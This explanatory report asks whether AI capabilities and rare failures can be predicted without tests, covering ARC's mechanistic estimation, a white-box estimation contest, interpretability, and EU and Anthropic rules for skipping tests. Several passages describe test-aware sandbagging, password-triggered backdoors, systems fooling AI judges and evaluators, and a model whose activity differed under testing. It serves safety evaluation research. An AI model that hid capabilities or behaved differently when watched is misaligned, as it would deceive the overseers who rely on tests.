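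The time limit applies only to using an explanation, not to finding it. In a second version of the principle, another program monitors the training and builds the explanation along the way, which may take about as long as the training itself. The Alignment Research Center thinks that doubling the compute would be a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe, but it would be a very large one for a benchmark score. A developer could reuse the explanation for many questions, but the method still makes most sense for behaviour that tests can't find, and much less for skills that developers can now test with few resources.

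Predicting capabilities from the weights may also require watching the training. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from reading its code than from seeing its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, we could not feasibly learn more from studying them than from testing the network. The centre hopes to get around this by recording each piece of structure as training creates it, but an outsider who downloads the published weights has no such record.

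### Three conditions, each one in a million

*Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain with a program that detects disasters. It reports one only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and researchers who understand the system's structure know that the three are independent. The probability of a disaster is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single case, or roughly 32,000 years at a million runs a second. Estimating the three conditions separately would take about a million runs each, or three seconds in total. These estimates would be rough, since there is a 37% chance that a one-in-a-million event never occurs in a million runs, but a hundred times as many runs would still take only five minutes.

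This shortcut works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of 10¹². At a billion prompts a day, the developer would expect one disaster every 2.7 million years, but a thousand would occur every day.

Three million runs would probably expose such an extreme error, because any run that met one condition would also meet the other two. A weaker connection would be much harder to notice. Suppose that when one condition holds, each of the others has a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding. The true probability is then 10⁻¹², a million times the estimate. But any given pair of conditions occurs together only once in a billion runs, so 3 million runs would almost certainly not reveal the connection.

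Connections like this are plausible in a capable system. The three conditions might be that the system can do something harmful, doesn't follow its instructions and gives an answer that looks innocent. One unusual prompt could bring about all three.

The centre accepts that assumptions of independence sometimes fail, but says that each failure has a reason, which an explanation can include to correct the estimate. This may be true, but the estimate is then only as good as the explanation, and the principle doesn't require the estimator to be able to check the explanation's accuracy.

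### Searching for rare outputs

Wilson Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways of estimating small probabilities in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used small language models with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often each would rank a particular token first on random inputs of a certain kind. They found the true probabilities by running the models about 4 billion times, and chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method was then limited to about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

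One approach was to search for inputs that produce the rare token, run the model mostly on inputs like those, and reweight the results to correct for that selection. If the search makes an input 1,000 times as common as it normally is, each success on it counts as a thousandth of a success. The other was to record the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to them, and extrapolate to the rare cases.

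Both did better than ordinary sampling, but the search, a cleverer kind of testing, did better than the extrapolation, which analyzed the model's internal activity. However, a search only succeeds if it can find suitable inputs, and someone could train a system to misbehave only after a long password that no search would find.

### Networks with random weights

Mechanistic estimation has succeeded most clearly on untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and turns negative results into 0. The weights were random, and the inputs were drawn at random from a bell curve. The researchers tried to estimate a particular network's average output from its weights.

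A single unit shows how anyone can do this without sampling. If the number *Z* going into the unit follows a standard bell curve, calculus gives the average of what comes out:

E[max(0, *Z*)] = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

An evaluator who tried 10,000 random values instead would typically be off by about 0.006.

Each unit in the next layer multiplies many of these outputs by weights and adds the results. A sum of many nearly independent numbers closely follows a bell curve, so the evaluator can calculate its average and spread, then repeat the calculation for the following layer. But the match isn't perfect, and the errors build up from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues therefore track cumulants, which are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones describe how much the units vary and how they vary together. Cumulants of third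 and higher order are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far the true distribution departs from one.

In a network with *n* units per layer, tracking cumulants up to order *K* gives a squared error that shrinks like 1/*n*ᴷ as *n* grows. In the basic method, each additional order makes the error about *n* times smaller and takes about *n* times as long. Sampling improves at the same rate, since *n* times as many runs also make the squared error *n* times smaller. Wu and colleagues cut the running time by a further factor of *n* by storing the largest tables of cumulants in a compressed form. They proved that for any fixed number of layers, and for high enough precision, this version is about *n* times faster than sampling. The proof covers networks that use polynomials instead of the rule about negative numbers, though they expect it to extend to other functions.

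In experiments with 256 units per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling at the highest order tried.

Mechanistic estimates also did well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step so that the output was 1 if a number exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average a small probability. Their method used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many runs, sampling does worse than guessing zero for anything rarer than 1 in 5,695. The mechanistic estimate, computed from the weights alone, was off by less than 30% for events a hundred times rarer, about 1 in 570,000. A tester using the same amount of computation would almost certainly never have seen such an event. The estimate was more accurate than every alternative they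 tried until the probabilities fell to around 1 in 50 million.

The centre has found similar methods for other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) covers several, such as estimating the share of possible answers that satisfy a random logic puzzle. As with the random networks, none of these problems involves training.

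The centre once hoped to show that mechanistic estimates could always beat sampling, if only slightly. The squared error of sampling after *N* runs is proportional to 1/*N*, so the sum of these errors over all *N* grows without limit. The stronger conjecture was that a mechanistic method could always make the corresponding sum finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) presents methods that achieve this for several problems, but also a counterexample, which an internal OpenAI model found and proved. The counterexample doesn't refute the original principle, which only requires matching sampling, but it means that even a perfect explanation doesn't guarantee this improvement over sampling.

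### A contest with sampling

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited others to improve on the centre's methods. Contestants wrote programs that received the weights of a random network and estimated the average output of each unit in its last layer, within a fixed amount of computation. Any method was allowed, including sampling, but the organisers strongly expected the best methods to avoid sampling.

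At first they were wrong. The networks in Phase 1 had 32 layers of 256 units, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, by AIcrowd, the company that ran the contest. Contestants had found ways to spread inputs evenly across all directions, so they needed fewer inputs. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey of the published methods, describes a mechanistic program that greatly improved on the centre's own approach, but its error was still about eight times that of evenly spread sampling on the same networks.

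For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 units, to help the mechanistic methods. The results were very different from those in Phase 1. *Everything we tried*, a report by 504aldo, a contestant then in about tenth place, estimates that analytic methods beat sampling by a factor of about 200 on these networks.

Another contestant measured how the comparison between an analytic method and ordinary sampling depends on a network's shape. The figures below, from *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, are the analytic method's squared error divided by that of sampling with a matched budget. A ratio below 1 means the analytic method is more accurate.

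| Layers | 64 units per layer | 256 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

So neither approach is better for random networks in general. The analytic method works better on wider networks, because sums of more numbers are closer to bell curves, and worse on deeper ones, because errors build up over more layers.

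504aldo's report also shows how much work the better method takes. With 1,024 units per layer, a full table of third-order cumulants has 1,024³ entries, or about a billion. The centre's own compressed version would have needed 3.7 times the permitted computation. By dropping the parts that mattered least, 504aldo got the cost down to about a quarter of the limit. The program also relies on some constants that 504aldo fitted to eight example networks, so its estimates don't follow from the weights alone. (Anthropic's Claude wrote all of the code, under 504aldo's direction.)

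### Networks with trained weights

Training destroys the randomness that these methods rely on. It adjusts the weights together, so small effects that would cancel out in a random network can add up to a skill. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because their estimates are only reliable while the weights are random.

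In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the programme to a proof by induction, which proves the first case and then shows that each case leads to the next. Random networks are part of the first case. The second part would be to update the estimate after each step of training, which Hilton expects to be much harder.

The centre has partial results for trained networks with a single, very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights from that layer to the output. Cumulants up to a fixed order are no longer enough, because in the worst case the largest ones may be of high order. The centre instead approximates the network by a polynomial with many terms and includes the polynomial's coefficients in the explanation. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from those coefficients. In 2025 the centre could do this by brute force if the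 hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and was still looking for an efficient method for layers that were large but not enormous.

Progress on the general problem has been slow. In June 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledged that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into an explanation that an estimator could use. It added that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag".

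### How far this is from a frontier system

The networks in Phase 2 of the contest have 16.8 million weights and a frontier system has many billions, but this difference in size matters less than the difference in kind.

A language model uses attention, which an MLP lacks, and reapplies the same weights for each token it produces. The centre expects networks that reuse their weights at every step to be much harder to analyse than MLPs, even when their weights are random, because repeated use can create complicated structure by chance.

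The output is different too, because a contestant estimates the average of a number that the network produces directly. Estimating how often a system gives good legal advice would require turning "good legal advice" into a mathematical function of the system's answer. The centre suggests using other AI systems as judges to detect disasters. The estimator would then have to analyse the judges' weights too, and a clever enough system might fool the judges.

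Another difficulty is that prompts, unlike random numbers from a bell curve, don't follow a simple formula. The centre concedes that nobody can work out from the weights how often people ask for help with homework or for advice about relationships, so someone has to measure it. This is the argument from the environment again. The centre accepts measurement here because training may have shaped a system to look good to its developers, while nothing has shaped the world's prompts in that way. That is reasonable for homework requests, but less convincing for people trying to defeat safeguards, because they choose their prompts to get around whatever the developer has checked.

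The centre's plan partly allows for such people. The developer would search for the kinds of input most likely to cause a disaster, estimate the probability that they do, and train the system to reduce that probability. The same search could help with capabilities, which depend on a system's best setup rather than its average one. But the estimator would then have to be accurate on inputs selected to produce unusual behaviour, which is harder than being accurate on random ones.

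### Proofs that use an interpretation

Mechanistic estimates come without a guarantee for any particular network. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues looked for guarantees in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to pick the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists. The simplest proof of such a network's accuracy is a complete test, which runs it on every list.

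Knowing how the network works makes the proof shorter. Its attention mechanism gives more weight to larger numbers, and the network then outputs the number with the most weight. It is most likely to go wrong when the other numbers in the list all add weight to the same wrong answer. For each choice of largest number and last number, the proof only has to consider lists that fill the remaining places with copies of those two and one other number. If the network gets these lists right, it gets the easier ones right too. This leaves roughly 64³ = 262,144 combinations, 64 times fewer. The reduction grows quickly with list length. There are about 10³⁶ lists of 20 numbers, far too many to test, but the proof has to consider hardly any more combinations.

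Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of such proofs and tried them on 151 networks they had trained from different random seeds. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and proofs based on a more faithful understanding guaranteed a higher accuracy.

The main obstacle was that a trained network follows its algorithm only approximately, and the rest of its calculation consists of small errors with no pattern. A proof has to allow for the possibility that these errors all push towards the wrong answer, and the allowances multiply as one part of the network feeds into another. They are manageable in a network with one layer, but with a hundred layers the proof could easily guarantee nothing. Mechanistic estimation treats the same errors as random, so that they mostly cancel out, but it gives no guarantee.

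Katz and colleagues' hardness result rules out a method that is fast for every network, but it doesn't rule out short proofs about networks with simple mechanisms, such as picking the largest number. Nobody has a comparably simple account of how a language model drafts a contract, and there may not be one.

### Interpretations that people can read

A rough interpretation can still predict behaviour that nobody has seen. In *Activation Atlas* (2019), Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong and colleagues made a visual map of the patterns inside an image classifier. They noticed that some of the patterns that counted towards "great white shark" looked like a baseball, perhaps because red stitching on white leather resembles a shark's gums and teeth. This suggested that adding a picture of a baseball to the corner of a photograph of a grey whale would make the classifier call the whale a great white shark,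 and a test confirmed it.

An ordinary benchmark of animal photographs would never have revealed this, since hardly anyone photographs whales next to baseballs. But the map only suggested where to look. Carter and colleagues couldn't tell from it how often the trick would work or whether the classifier had other weaknesses, and they had to run the classifier to find out whether the trick worked at all. Used this way, interpretability helps testers choose better tests.

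A full explanation could do more, but Anthropic's interpretability team has stopped making one its main aim. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, from December 2026, Jack Lindsey explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to get, and that the team will concentrate on safety work that can be useful within 18 months. Because the team based this decision on what will be useful soon, it doesn't show that a complete account is impossible, but it does mean that a team with full access to a frontier system's weights doesn't expect to explain it completely in time for the next few releases.

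The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors that use these tools, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The monitors can reveal things that the model's answers don't show, but only when the model is run on a task, because they depend on its activity during the task.

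## Can a prediction be trusted without tests to check it?

A developer who skips a test because of a forecast needs a reason to believe the forecast. Usually the reason is that the predictor has been right about other systems or tasks, which people know only because they ran tests and compared the results with the predictions. So even if a predictor makes some tests unnecessary, developers still need others to check its accuracy.

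A predictor that needs tests to check it can still be useful, because checking it on a few cases may let people rely on it for many more. How many more depends on how many checks it has passed and what those checks covered.

### How many checks a predictor needs

Suppose a model predicts whether a system will succeed at a task, and is wrong 5% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that *n* predictions are all correct is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 59 predictions, where it is 4.8%. So if a model makes 59 predictions and all are correct, people can say with 95% confidence that it is wrong less than 5% of the time.

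A single mistake raises the number of predictions needed from 59 to 93. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 correct predictions in a row, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

These numbers are easy to reach when the predictions concern single tasks. A developer with 10,000 tasks can run the system on 59 of them, chosen at random. If the predictor was right on all 59, the developer can use it for the other 9,941 and avoid more than 99% of the testing. Relying on the predictor this way is sound because the 59 tasks were a random sample of the 10,000.

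Predictions about whole systems are much harder to check. A company that releases ten systems a year would need six years to check 59 of them, and by then the oldest would be a poor guide to the newest. Nobody can randomly sample systems that don't exist yet, so the 95% confidence applies only to systems like those already checked. For the same reason, aviation regulators ask for new tests when a design departs from familiar ones.

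For dangerous capabilities, even a long record of correct predictions may be worth very little. Suppose people have checked 59 systems and none could help design a pathogen. A predictor that predicts "no" for every system would have a perfect record, but it would miss the first system that could. To show that a predictor misses fewer than 5% of dangerous systems, people would have to check it on 59 systems that have the capability. If no such system has ever existed, nobody knows whether the predictor would detect one.

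A proof could justify trusting a prediction without tests, since it doesn't depend on a track record. But nobody has proved what a large language system can do, so the track record is usually the only evidence that predictions about such systems can be trusted.

### Why test results need a theory too

People who favour prediction can reply that tests have the same weakness. Evaluators run a system on a few thousand tasks and use the results to predict what it would do on others.

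Two imaginary systems show how much these conclusions depend on assumptions. One is a table that lists the right answer to every test question. It gets full marks but can't do anything else, and evaluators who see only the test questions and its answers can't tell it from a system that has the skill. The other is good at designing weapons, but it recognises the test questions and passes only those to a component that answers poorly. The same evaluators can't tell it from a system that lacks the skill.

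Evaluators believe that a language system is more than a table of answers because they know how people build and train these systems. Test scores alone could not have established this. A score is evidence of a capability only when combined with some theory of the system, even an unwritten one.

Both examples exaggerate real problems. Systems sometimes memorise benchmark answers that have leaked into their training data, and some can tell when they are being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the system's abilities and risks, reports that it mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier systems. Its internal activity also appeared to differ between tests and real use, though Anthropic had found only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

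Tests also give limited information about rare failures. By the same arithmetic as for predictors, 300 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1%, and only for inputs like those tested. A system with a million users a day could still fail thousands of them.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't make a forecast as good as a test. Cen and Alur (2024) conclude in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should at least be able to give an AI system inputs and see its outputs. One reason is that auditors can definitively attribute this evidence to the system, while other evidence is less conclusive. If a system writes a working attack on a piece of software during a test, auditors know it can do so, whatever anyone predicted.

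Tests lose much of this advantage when evaluators want to show that a system can't do something, because evaluators can't try every prompt. But a forecast from the training recipe usually also has to extrapolate from earlier systems to the new one, so it can go wrong in more ways.

Cen and Alur also compare an audit to a court trial, in which one side bears the burden of proof. Suppose the rules require a system to fail less than 1% of the time, and evaluators see no failures in 50 tests. If they presume the system complies, they have found no reason to reject it. If they presume it doesn't, they need far more than 50 tests, because a system that fails 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of passing all 50.

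A developer might say that nobody has shown its predictor to be unreliable, and a regulator might answer that nobody has shown it to be reliable. When a mistake could be catastrophic, whoever wants to skip the test should have to show that the predictor is reliable.

### Testing the predictor instead of the system

Alan Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, proposes checking how well developers can forecast their own systems' results. Chan works on AI policy at GovAI, a research organisation, and calls this procedure a prediction evaluation. If developers needed a regulator's approval to release a system, it could work like this:

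1. The developer gives the regulator the system and the results of its own tests.
2. The regulator writes new tests of the same kinds of task, with a wider variety of inputs.
3. The developer's staff go to a monitored place where they can't run the system on the new tests.
4. The regulator describes each new test in detail, and the staff predict whether the system will pass it.
5. Someone runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions.

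If the staff do little better than chance, they probably don't understand how their test results carry over to new situations. The regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring after release, or delay the release.

Chan expects random guessing to score 50% on yes-or-no questions, but always predicting failure scores much higher if the system fails most of the tests. A better standard, which Chan also suggests, is to compare the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the system's size and training computation. A developer that can't beat that group has learned little from its tests.

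The direction of the errors matters too, because underestimating a dangerous skill is usually worse than overestimating it. But if the regulator punishes underestimates more heavily, developers can protect themselves by predicting that their systems will succeed at every task. Chan suggests also grading the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate.

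Chan reports no trial of the procedure and raises the objection that a developer who doubts its tests could just run more of them instead of predicting anything. Running more tests makes sense if they are easy to run and the extra ones cover the situations that matter. A prediction evaluation is more useful when extra tests can't cover those situations, because it helps people decide how far to trust the results where nobody will test.

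Researchers have already used parts of the procedure. OpenAI recorded forecasts of GPT-4's programming scores before its training finished, and Zhou and colleagues scored their assessors on held-out benchmarks. But in both cases the people who made the predictor also chose the tests, so they could have chosen ones that favored it, which Chan's regulator would prevent.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has proposed "understanding-based" evaluations, which would check whether developers understand what kind of system their training produced and why. Hubinger's main concern is that a system with harmful aims might deceive evaluators by behaving well in order to pass their tests, and they would have to outwit it to discover those aims. He thinks it may be easier to avoid training such a system than to detect one, so he wants to evaluate developers' understanding of their training.

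Hubinger's proposal still relies on testing to measure capabilities, but developers would also have to show more understanding of their systems as those systems became more capable. Hubinger thinks it would be hard for a system to hide a capability if developers trained it directly on the task, because every step of that training pushes towards better performance.

Nobody could run an understanding-based evaluation from Hubinger's proposal alone, because it was unclear how a developer could prove that it understands a system. Hubinger considered several starting points and found each of them insufficient:

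- Developers could predict the system's behaviour, as in Chan's procedure.
- One team could plant a flaw in a system and challenge another team to find it.
- Researchers could state which parts of a network produce some behaviour, scramble the activity of all the other parts, and check that the behaviour stays the same. This method, called causal scrubbing, has a loophole. An explanation on which every part matters always passes, because it leaves nothing to scramble.
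- Developers could get rid of a fault by removing the training data that caused it, instead of adding new training to suppress it. For the largest systems, retraining to check this would be extremely expensive.

Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that removing data may not be enough, since most of the system's hacking skill survived.

### What regulators and developers accept

Current rules let developers use forecasts to plan tests, and let them shorten tests of systems similar to ones they have already assessed. The main example is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission in 2025, covers the most advanced systems. The drafters expected the chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

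Companies that sign up must sort each major risk into tiers, based mainly on what systems can do. They must also estimate when they will have a system in a higher tier than any they have now. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions. Estimating ahead gives the company time to prepare safeguards, but it doesn't excuse any system from testing.

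The Code also lets companies use training computation to decide when to test. For example, a company might run quick automated tests each time the computation used to train a system doubles. Before release, it must still carry out a full assessment, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour.

The nearest thing to an exemption is for a system that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the reference model. The company must already have found the reference model's risks acceptable, or have released it before the Code was published. The new system then has to meet three conditions:

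- The company doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new system to cause the harm in question.
- The new system scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of skills relevant to the risk, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- The company knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

A company that meets these conditions doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators for that risk. But it still has to run the benchmarks to show that it meets them, which takes less work than the assessments it skips. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another or complete those assessments.

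Anthropic used to have a rule that let it skip some tests. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 explains that the company had to run comprehensive safety tests if a system was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo them. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective computation, which counts better training methods as extra computation, or six months of accumulated improvements from further training and elicitation. If a system met neither criterion, the addendum states that "no further testing is necessary".

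Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so Anthropic did not have to run new tests of catastrophic risks. It chose to run a shorter set of automated tests anyway, partly to check its assumptions about safety.

A rule based on computation is only as reliable as the link between computation and capability. For example, asking GPT-3 to reason step by step greatly improved its arithmetic without any extra training. The six-month condition partly allows for such discoveries, but a good one may spread much sooner.

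In 2026, Anthropic shortened its tests of Claude Sonnet 5 because the model was less capable than the company's best system, Claude Mythos 5. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic ran only automated tests. It didn't have experts try to get dangerous help from the model, or run trials measuring how much the model helps people with a task. It also didn't repeat an internal survey about AI research, saying that its analysis of Mythos 5 "bounds the case" for Sonnet 5.

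The argument is that if a stronger system can't do something dangerous, a weaker one can't either. For AI research, the automated tests supported this argument fairly well. When the systems had to write a compiler, for example, Mythos 5 passed 85.3% of the complex tests, Sonnet 5 passed 76.1%, and the older Claude Opus 4.7 passed 70.4%. Mythos 5 was ahead on every test of this kind, so it was a suitable comparison for Sonnet 5.

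The comparison for new biological weapons was weaker. Anthropic judged Sonnet 5 to be about as capable as Claude Opus 4.8 and repeated the conclusion it had reached for that system. But Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on one of the two automated tests for this risk, which involved predicting whether modified virus shells would assemble properly. This means Opus 4.8's skills weren't an upper limit on Sonnet 5's, though one better result doesn't show that Sonnet 5 was dangerous.

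The same problem appeared with Claude Haiku 5.5, a small system released in October 2026. Anthropic (2026) again used only automated tests for chemical and biological risks, because Haiku 5.5 was not among its most capable systems. Yet Haiku 5.5 beat both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic still judged it less able to help develop new biological weapons, because it struggled to design new sequences from its predictions and to carry out long research tasks.

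An overall ranking can therefore hide differences in narrow skills, and sometimes even the overall difference is small. Anthropic applied its conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 and AI research to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored 167.93 on the company's capability index to Opus 5.5's 169.12. The conclusion is safe if Opus 5.5 was far below the danger threshold, but if it was only just below, a gap of about one point on an average of many tests would be a weak reason to skip testing a particular skill.

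### When a forecast can justify skipping a test

The EU Code requires companies to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainty, including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The Code gives no formula, but developers could use a similar margin for forecasts, skipping a test only if the forecast is well below the danger threshold and requiring a wider gap for predictors that have been less accurate.

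Suppose a developer uses harmless tasks to stand in for a dangerous skill. It treats a system as dangerous if the system can do at least 50% of the tasks with the best available prompts and tools. The errors in the developer's past forecasts average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

A forecast of 30% is 20 points, or four standard deviations, below the 50% threshold. If the errors follow a bell curve, the system has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of reaching the threshold, which may justify skipping the test. A forecast of 45% is only one standard deviation below the threshold, so the chance is about 1 in 6 and the developer should run the test.

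How small the chance must be depends on the cost of a mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the system is over the threshold, *L* the loss if the developer wrongly treats it as safe, and *C* the cost of a test that would reveal the danger. The test is worth running if

*pL* > *C*

With a test that costs $50,000, the rule gives these limits:

| Loss from a mistake | Skip the test only if the chance of danger is below | Highest forecast that allows this |
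|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 20 | 42% |
| $10 million | 1 in 200 | 37% |
| $1 billion | 1 in 20,000 | 31% |
| $10 billion | 1 in 200,000 | 28% |

A forecast of 30% is therefore low enough if a mistake would cost $1 billion, but not if it would cost $10 billion.

The lower rows depend heavily on the bell curve. Without assuming anything about the shape of the errors, we can show only that the chance of an error of at least *k* standard deviations in one direction is no more than 1/(1 + *k*²). For four standard deviations, that limit is 1 in 17, compared with the bell curve's 1 in 32,000. To check directly that such errors are rarer than 1 in 20,000, a developer would need about 60,000 predictions without one. So a good track record can't by itself justify skipping a test when a mistake would be catastrophic, though it can when a mistake would only be expensive.

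Predictions are also less reliable for systems unlike past ones, because errors tend to grow as predictors move away from what people have checked. For Zhou and colleagues' assessors, the calibration error was more than three times as large on unfamiliar benchmarks as on familiar kinds of task. If the standard deviation in the example doubles to 10 points for a much larger system, a forecast of 30% is only two standard deviations below the threshold. The chance of danger then rises to about 1 in 44, so the developer should run the test if a mistake would cost more than about $2.2 million.

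A developer can estimate its predictor's error by fitting the predictor to small systems and checking its forecasts for larger ones that already exist. If the new system was trained by a method that none of the old ones used, this doesn't give a good estimate, and the developer needs to test the system even if the predictor forecasts low capability.

Test scores also have errors. If a system's true success rate is 45%, a test of 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is no more precise than the forecast. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points. The developer can instead average the forecast with the smaller test's score, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points if their errors are independent.

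A very high forecast, such as 80%, can also make a test unnecessary, because the developer can assume that the system is dangerous and add safeguards. Anthropic does something similar for help with known chemical and biological weapons. It says it is hard to be sure whether Sonnet 5 crosses its threshold for that risk, but it applies the safeguards as if it does. If the safeguards turn out to be unnecessary, the main downside is that they stop some people from using the system for legitimate work.

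Developers who follow a rule like this should still test some of the systems it would let them skip, chosen at random. If they test only when a forecast is close to the threshold, they will never discover that some of their low forecasts were badly wrong.
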